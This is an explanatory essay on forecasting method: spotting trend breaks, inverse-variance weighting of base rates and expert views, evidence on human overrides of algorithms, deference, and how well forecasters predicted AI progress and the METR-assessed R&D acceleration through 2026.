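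A forecaster could react sooner by accepting weaker evidence, but would then get more false alarms. Suppose someone checks a steady trend every month with a test that wrongly reports a break 5% of the time. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The chance is lower in practice because the checks share most of their data, but someone who watches many trends will still get many false alarms.

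Averaging the old slope and the new one, as forecasters may do when they are unsure whether a break is real, would have made a forecast for the following year less accurate. The best score was 154 in November 2025, and Globaia, an educational site that charts Epoch AI's data, gives 174 for November 2026.

| Slope used from November 2025 | Forecast for November 2026 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 (8.3 a year) | 162 | 12 |
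| Average of the two (11.9 a year) | 166 | 8 |
| After April 2024 (15.5 a year) | 169 | 5 |

Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results arrive, so earlier scores can shift by a few points. Still, the averaged forecast was behind by about half a year of progress at the newer pace.

Averaging the two slopes gave the old data too much weight. The main alternative to the bent line was a straight line through all four years, whose slope, like the average, lies between 8.3 and 15.5. Averaging therefore gave much the same forecast as assuming no break, although the evidence favoured a break by nearly six to one. Giving the new slope 85% of the weight and the average 15% would have produced a forecast of about 15 points a year.

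The error grows much faster for a quantity that keeps doubling. Suppose a time horizon used to double every eight months and now doubles every four. Averaging the old rate of 1.5 doublings a year with the new rate of 3 gives 2.25, which implies a 23-fold increase over two years. The new rate alone implies a 64-fold increase.

Averaging would have worked better if reasoning models had produced a one-off jump and progress had then returned to its old pace. In April 2024 nobody could have ruled this out from the scores, but by the end of 2025 twenty months of faster progress were evidence against it.

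### Did progress speed up again?

Even the newer slope was too low for 2026, which might mean that the trend had broken again. METR looked for such a break inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, using the scores of unreleased models, figures on computing power and about 15 interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and progress in the earlier period was already faster than in the years before it.

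On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Adding models from other companies lowers the ratio to 1.4, according to Globaia. The lower ratio may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and then caught up, but it may be too low if the rivals had trained their earlier models more closely for these benchmarks. The rise from 154 to 174 on the public index was about 1.3 times as steep as the previous trend, which also suggests a smaller speed-up across the industry, though this estimate depends on a single model at each end.

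Outsiders can't easily tell whether this was a change of slope or a jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress stepped up once, with the Mythos model, and nothing else changed. The unreleased models make that explanation much less likely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could help other companies go faster.

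METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its rough guess is that about 80% of it came from using AI to do the research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, though this is the least certain part of the assessment. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff in informal polls said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

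Code output is also an ambiguous early sign of a break. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that each researcher was more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa was right, researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

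Anthropic's speed-up also shows that people can easily miss a break as it happens. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. METR thought Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders had expected the speed-up even later. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post that extrapolated the trend in task length, put a doubling of research speed at about early 2028.

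The next year should show whether AI progress has settled at a faster pace or will keep accelerating. Globaia reports that if the present pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the earlier rate. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, a model by the *AI 2027* forecasters gives four to five years of progress. On Anthropic's index, the first path would be a gain of roughly 30 points and the second a gain of roughly 60 to 75. The two paths would probably look much the same for the first few months.

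## When should a base rate or expert judgement override your own estimate?

Base rates, expert opinion and your own estimate seldom agree. It is usually better to average them, giving the most weight to the kind that has been most accurate in the past, than to pick one and lose the information in the others. A base rate overrides your own estimate when it gets nearly all the weight.

### Weighting two estimates

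Suppose the errors of two estimates, x₁ and x₂, have standard deviations of σ₁ and σ₂. If neither estimate is biased and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate weighted average is

(x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each estimate's weight is inversely proportional to its variance, so an estimate with half the typical error of another gets four times the weight. Partial pooling uses the same rule.

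Say a software team expects to finish a project in 12 months. Similar projects took 24 months on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The team looks up its old estimates and finds that their errors had a standard deviation of 12 months. The weights are then in the ratio 1/36 to 1/144, or 4 to 1, and the forecast is

0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 12 = 21.6 months.

Its standard deviation is 1/√(1/36 + 1/144), or 5.4 months, slightly better than the 6 months for the base rate alone.

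If the team had instead trusted its feeling that it could estimate to within about 3 months, the weights would have been 1 to 4 and the forecast 14.4 months. The two forecasts differ only because they assume different errors for the team's own estimate. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so the team should base its assumed error on its track record.

The team should also correct its own estimate for bias before averaging. If its old estimates were 5 months too short on average, it should start from 17 months instead of 12, which gives an average of 22.6 months.

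Related errors matter more. The team may have had the same past projects in mind when it made its own estimate. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight for the first estimate is

(σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the base rate's weight is (144 − 36)/(36 + 144 − 72) = 1, so the team's own estimate should get no weight. In general, the less accurate estimate should get no positive weight once the correlation reaches the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger.

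For yes-or-no questions, the same reasoning is easier in odds:

new odds = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't. Fox thought 40% of curriculum teams never finished, which puts the odds of failure at 2:3. Suppose a publisher has paid a team an advance, and teams that fail are only a third as likely to have had one as teams that finish. Multiplying the odds by one third gives 2:9, or an 18% chance of failure.

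A source's reliability affects the likelihood ratio of its predictions. If an adviser predicts success for 90% of the projects that succeed but also for 80% of those that fail, the adviser's approval has a ratio of only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so it raises a 10% chance of success to about 11%. Moving a 1% base rate to even odds requires evidence with a ratio of 99, which few people have.

### The chance that your argument is wrong

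A forecaster who reasons from the details can arrive at a probability very close to 0 or 1. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that its argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe if it does. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

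The report's chance of being wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In another study, about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors, though many such errors would not change a paper's conclusion.

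Ord and colleagues suggest estimating P(A), the probability that an argument is sound, by asking separately whether the underlying theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly and whether the calculations are right. Someone who is 99% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the model and 99% sure of the arithmetic should be only 93% sure of the argument.

The formula matters most for extreme claims. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so the figure only shows that physicists considered a disaster impossible if their theories were right. The chance that the theories were wrong has to be estimated separately. This doesn't mean the collider is dangerous, because a disaster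 could be very unlikely even if the theories were wrong.

When an argument puts a probability at one in a billion, doubt about the argument is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any alternative is higher. For many other forecasts, doubt could move the estimate either way. One objection is that the chance of a flaw never reaches zero, so no risk could ever be shown to be small enough. Ord and his co-authors answer that a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million.

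They leave P(X given not A) as a rough guess. For ordinary forecasts a base rate is a sensible choice, because it is what you would believe without the argument. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while Feynman's failure rate for mature rockets, 1 in 50, implied about 1 in 25 for a Shuttle with two boosters. Someone 99% sure of the managers' reasoning should have calculated

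0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/25 = 0.00041,

or about 1 in 2,400. Even with almost complete trust in the managers, the risk was about forty times what they claimed.

### Broken legs

Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians with formulas in the 1950s, also described a case where anyone should ignore the formula. A sociologist's equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. If a newly broken leg is a thousand times rarer on cinema nights than on nights at home, the odds of going fall from 9:1 to 9:1,000, a probability of less than 1%.

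The sociologist can easily check that the professor's leg is broken. Broken legs are so rare that the equation's data probably contain no examples, and everyone knows from other experience that a broken leg makes an evening out unlikely. A hunch that the professor looks tired is much weaker evidence, because he was probably tired on many of the nights in the data, so the 90% figure already accounts for it.

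Almost every case has something unusual about it, so people can find a reason to override a rule whenever they want one. Researchers have measured the effects of letting them do so in sales forecasting, hiring and bail decisions.

### Sales forecasts

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected over 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies based in Britain. Software made each initial forecast, and staff could then change it, for instance if they knew of a promotion planned for the following month. On average, they changed 75% of the forecasts.

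At three of the companies, the changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Large changes helped most, while small ones, many of which looked like tinkering, made little difference and sometimes did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because a large change takes courage, so people make one only when they have good information.

Downward changes helped much more than upward ones, and over a third of the upward changes moved the forecast in the wrong direction. If the companies had banned upward changes, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference a little, because forecasting 300 sales when the true figure is 100 counts as a 200% error, while a forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100%. But the error measure doesn't explain why so many upward changes went the wrong way. Fildes, Goodwin and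 colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, suggest that optimism was the cause.

At the fourth company, a retailer, upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. The staff were often estimating how much stock they would need to avoid running out, rather than how much they would probably sell. Before overriding a forecast, or blaming someone who did, it is worth checking that both figures estimate the same quantity.

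### Hiring and bail

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of simple service job. Workers often left within a few months, which was expensive because the firms had paid to train them. After the firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, new hires stayed about 25% longer.

Managers could still choose a yellow applicant over a green one, and on average they made 22% of the possible exceptions. If they had done so only when they had information the test didn't capture, the managers who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. Instead, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time.

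Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where green applicants had turned the job down. To check, they looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later. The greens in this group stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a gap that could be due to chance. Workers hired as exceptions didn't seem to produce more per hour either. The researchers warn that managers' judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs.

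Bail decisions are harder to study because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) addressed this problem by studying a large American city where the court assigned 62 judges to cases more or less at random. This let them use the defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the city's risk-scoring algorithm, set to release the same share of defendants as that judge.

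The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. On average, the people they released missed court or were arrested again 2.4 percentage points more often than the people the algorithm would have released. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and used the information in the risk score in much the same way, so their advantage seems to have come from facts the score left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Angelova and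 colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Their estimates of individual judges' performance were too noisy to identify the good ones reliably, so a court couldn't simply let only the best 10% override the algorithm.

| Setting | How often people overrode the rule | Average result | Overrides that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 75% of forecasts | Error 3.6 points lower at three of four companies | Large changes and downward changes |
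| Hiring | 22% of possible exceptions | Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner | None identified |
| Bail | 18% of cases | Missed court dates and new arrests 2.4 points higher | Those of about 10% of judges, who seem to have used relevant facts missing from the score |

Sales staff may have done better than most judges because they often knew about an event, such as a promotion, that the software had no data on, which is close to a real broken-leg case. People who want to override a rule should therefore write down the fact that justifies it and how far it should move the forecast, then check later whether the change helped. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of companies claimed to record their reasons for changing forecasts, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

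### The COVID-19 vaccine

In early 2020, base rates suggested that a new vaccine would take years to develop. *Fighting the War Against COVID-19 via Cell-Based Regenerative Medicine* gives an average development time of over ten years, and *Development and implementation of a potential coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) vaccine* gives five to ten. These figures depend on when development is counted as starting. The first paper gives five years for the Ebola vaccine, while *An Overview of Vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 in the COVID-19 Pandemic Era* gives about 27.

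For COVID-19, a natural starting point is 11 January 2020, when China published the virus's genetic sequence, according to *Expedited COVID-19 vaccine trials*. American regulators authorised the first vaccine for emergency use on 11 December, eleven months later.

Experts expected COVID-19 vaccines to become available quickly, but they arrived even sooner. In *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (2020), Kane, Moyer and colleagues warned that past vaccines might be a poor guide because the research effort was unprecedented. They surveyed 28 vaccine experts in late June and early July 2020. The typical best guess, reported in *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (2022), was that the general public in the United States or Canada would be able to get a vaccine in September or October 2021. Every American adult was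 eligible by 19 April 2021, about five months earlier.

Ordinary Americans surveyed at about the same time had a median guess of August 2021, slightly closer than the experts', though their individual answers varied much more. *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas, Sanicas and colleagues, 2020) reported an expert estimate of 12 to 18 months, which was closer still.

The experts were right to abandon the ten-year figure and could have moved further from it, because most of the usual causes of delay were visibly absent or much weaker by the summer of 2020.

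| Usual cause of delay | What people could see by July 2020 |
|---|---|
| Finding out which part of the virus to target | Research on earlier coronaviruses had already identified a good target |
| Developing a way to make the vaccine | Messenger RNA technology let developers design a candidate from the genetic sequence |
| Companies waiting for one trial to succeed before paying for the next, or for factories | Governments were paying in advance |
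| Waiting for enough people in a trial to catch the disease | The virus was spreading widely |
| Queues at the regulator | Regulators were giving these vaccines priority |

Three candidates had also reached the final stage of testing by the time of the survey, and eight more were in the middle stage. The ten-year average included years of early work that these candidates had already finished.

None of this showed that a vaccine would work, so on that question the record of past trials still deserved a lot of weight. The experts gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would find no benefit. Pfizer then announced about 90% efficacy on 9 November, according to the timeline in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*. One success doesn't show that 40% was too high, but the world needed only one vaccine to work. If three candidates each had an independent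 50% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. The true chance was probably lower, since a mistake about immunity to the virus could have caused all three to fail.

People have also wrongly expected to beat the base rate for vaccines. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but more than forty years later none has been approved. Scientists had identified the virus and governments had good reason to hurry, but the main cause of delay remained, because HIV mutates quickly and hides from the immune system. A forecaster who thinks this time is different should list the usual causes of delay and check that each one is gone.

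### How much should you defer?

Sometimes the only evidence against your estimate is that other people disagree with it. Philosophers and forecasters have argued for years about how much such disagreement should count.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga defended giving a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend who is an equally good judge watch a close horse race and disagree about which horse won. Elga thought you should consider your friend as likely to be right as you are. If you favoured yourself each time this happened, you would eventually conclude that you were the better judge, even though nobody had checked any of the results.

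The best reply comes from another philosopher, Thomas Kelly, who argued that the original evidence still matters. If you read it correctly and your friend misread it, meeting halfway gives the misreading as much weight as the correct reading. This argument is convincing when people can recheck the reasoning, as with a calculation. It helps less with a hunch, because whoever is wrong usually feels just as sure.

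Giving another forecaster's estimate the same weight as your own doesn't always mean averaging the two. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 80%, a likelihood ratio of 4. The combined evidence has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises the estimate to 94%. Averaging, which gives 80%, makes sense if they both found the same evidence.

Gregory Lewis went further than Elga in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), an essay on the EA Forum. He recommended forming your own impression of a question but acting on the combined view of everyone competent to judge it, in which your impression counts as just one of many. Someone who knew how able all these people were would seldom have a reason to give your impression extra weight. Lewis still wanted people to form and share their own impressions, which addresses the common complaint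 that nobody would think for themselves if everyone followed his advice.

Even if you defer to experts, you still have to decide who is competent. Someone asking how soon AI will transform the economy could consult economists or AI researchers, and might get very different answers. This is the reference class problem, with people instead of past cases. Choosing between them takes some understanding of the question itself, so deference can't completely replace your own judgement.

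Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He thought incentives determine whether an outsider can know better. If a share price is obviously too low, somebody can get rich by buying, so an amateur shouldn't expect to find many such bargains. But nobody at a central bank gets rich by choosing a better policy. Yudkowsky had sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and he considered them vindicated when the bank changed course in 2013 and the economy improved.

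But people can tell a story about bad incentives for almost any institution they disagree with, and they remember the times they were right. Even the Japanese example is mixed, since inflation stayed below the bank's 2% target for most of the following decade. Yudkowsky was also choosing a side in a dispute among economists, which is much easier than beating all of them. To test his approach, people would have to record, before knowing the outcome, every case in which it implied the official view was wrong, and then count how often that was true.

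These disagreements matter less when experts have a good record on the same kind of question. Elga, Lewis and Yudkowsky would presumably all trust a meteorologist about tomorrow's rain. They would be more likely to disagree about a forecast for 2050, where nobody has a record and it isn't clear who the experts are.

### A hundred experts who share a mistake

As with the forecasts of energy costs, averaging many opinions does little to remove an error that the experts share. If the errors of n equally accurate experts have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

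n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth | Limit, however many there are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred experts are worth about two independent ones.

Suppose we add one person who is as accurate as each of the hundred but whose errors are unrelated to theirs. The inverse-variance rule gives this person 1/(1 + 1.98) of the weight, or about a third. That is a good reason to consult someone from another field who uses different data. It could also justify giving your own view a lot of weight against a large consensus, but only if you are about as accurate as the experts and reached your view independently. Most amateurs' views are not independent, because they learned about the subject from the experts' own work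 or from journalists who interviewed them.

Forecasters can estimate the correlation between experts' errors by checking old forecasts to see whether the experts missed in the same direction at the same time. On a question nobody has forecast before, they can at least ask how many separate sources of data the experts relied on.

### AI forecasters

In 2026 AI systems became an obvious choice to defer to on short-range questions. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the continually updated test ForecastBench, announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

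The newsletter Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, attributes much of this success to speed. In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take a person a week, so it can look up a base rate for almost every part of a question. For one Metaculus question, an AI read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one company's AI produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars.

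On questions that will be settled within a few months, most people should give an AI forecast more weight than their own guess unless they have relevant information that the AI lacked. The competition results are somewhat weaker evidence than the ForecastBench result because the human entrants may not have been the best in the world.

We can't infer much from this about forecasts for 2035. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and AI systems haven't forecast well for long enough to have a multi-year record. Looking up base rates quickly may also help less when few past cases are relevant. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. Many long-range questions are like this because their answers depend on earlier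 events.

Asking several AI systems doesn't solve the problem either, because they learn from much of the same text and their errors are probably correlated. Agreement among ten of them about the next decade may be little better evidence than a forecast from one.

Researchers could get an answer sooner by training an AI only on text written before some past date, then asking it to forecast what happened next. They would have to keep out every trace of later events. The AI would also have less text to learn from than current systems, so a poor score might be weak evidence of how well current systems forecast.

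## How did outside views do on AI progress from 2022 to 2026?

Most people who made forecasts about AI after 2021, including AI experts and superforecasters, expected it to improve more slowly than it did. Those who assumed the recent trend would continue came closer. People who expected little change in economic growth and employment have been right so far.

Forecasters were already underestimating AI progress before ChatGPT. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests from 2021 to 2023 in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts with later scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems. The actual scores were near or above the top of the ranges that both experts and superforecasters had thought possible.

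### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and revised their answers after discussing them in teams. They could win prizes for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

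By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened on four AI questions, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

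| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters, but they too had given each of these results less than a 50% chance. Expecting little change usually works on the short-range political questions that superforecasters are known for, but the habit may have hurt them on AI.

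Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, after underestimating it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

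The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The two groups also did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, though, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions favoured these rules because they asked about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A no-change rule can therefore do well across a tournament while failing on the few quantities that are changing fast.

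### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute had hoped that short-run results would show whether to trust the superforecasters' or the experts' long-run forecasts, which differed widely. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

Nobody can score those forecasts yet, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. People who did this well tended to give lower estimates of the risk, which could be a reason to believe the lower figures. But superforecasters did better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed such questions with each other.

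Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. A better test would be whether participants who expected fast progress on the AI questions also expected more danger, but four results would be too few to settle that either.

### The monthly expert panel

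In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found few differences between these kinds of expert. The table compares some median forecasts from the experts with results from the panel's pages and from Todd.

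| Question | Median expert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

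The best FrontierMath score was 19% at the time of the survey. Experts expected the score to take five years to rise as much as it did in little more than one, and only 23% of them expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Members of the public expected even slower progress, with a median forecast of 50% for 2030.

Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. That access could inflate scores, but it is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because AI later succeeded on open problems, which had no known answers to leak.

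The programming result is less clear-cut than the mathematics one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33%, a level the median expert had not expected until five years later. But a reader noted in the comments that the problem set had only fifteen problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The standard error of that score is about 12 percentage points. Earlier models had solved three of the fifteen between them, though no single model had solved all three. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems, so the panel's forecast was too low even if luck raised GPT-5.2's score.

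When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task was 1.5 hours. The panel forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means 1.18 doublings in 8.4 months, or one about every seven months. Todd's forecast of six hours implies a doubling about every four months from the same starting point. While the survey was still open, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes, so most of the increase that the panel expected by the end of the year had already happened.

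Superforecasters have since become less cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that their median date for AI completing eight-hour tasks was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. They also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. According to a summary quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, they expected AI to beat superforecasters at forecasting by 2028, two years before the experts' date. AI had probably matched them by July 2026.

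### Famous problems in mathematics

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The work took thousands of AI agents 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026).

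Researchers' median of 2054 still left some chance of success by 2026. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply a chance of about 5% by the end of 2026. The result alone could have been a 1-in-20 surprise that required little rethinking, but AI went on to solve many other problems, which shows that the researchers had misjudged how good AI would become at mathematics in general. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that included solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, by the ranking cited in thezvi (2026), *New Math from OpenAI*. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, as Inc. Russia reported.

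In August and September 2025, the expert panel considered a similar question, whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many who gave low figures argued from a base rate, because people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

That record is a rate of 0.04 solutions a year. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the 2.3 years to the end of 2027 is

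1 − e^(−0.04 × 2.3) = 9%,

and the chance by the end of 2030 is 19%. These are almost exactly the panel's medians for those dates, although its members may have arrived at them in other ways. The base rate was a poor guide because in none of those 25 years could AI do research mathematics.

Many panelists' low figures also partly reflect how they read the question. The prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award, so these panelists considered the early dates almost impossible whatever AI could do.

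People who reasoned from the details also disagreed with one another. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said that a company team working with mathematicians was close to solving a Millennium problem (later identified as Navier–Stokes) and might do so within a year and a half. That June the president of the Clay Institute said AI was very far from contributing anything serious to any of the Millennium problems. A rival company solved Navier–Stokes about twenty months after the first statement and fifteen after the second. DeepMind's head knew how the work was going, but outsiders could reasonably have dismissed the January statement as publicity.

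### Following the recent trend

Another group did much better on benchmarks. A survey by the website AI Digest drew 421 forecasters at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. Most were early in their careers and had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

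| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

A no-change forecast would have been far too low on all five. The survey forecasters expected large gains on all of them, but overestimated one result and underestimated others. Epoch AI thinks they did worst on Cybench partly because some of them failed to extrapolate the existing trend.

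The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were typically too low and later ones a little too high, so the errors offset each other in the overall median.

Forecasters could also give ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. The ranges contained it 70% to 87% of the time on the five benchmarks, which is good calibration, but only 58% of the time on the revenue of AI companies, where the median forecast was about half the true figure. Forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. They had several years of benchmark results to extend but worse data on AI's effects outside the laboratory.

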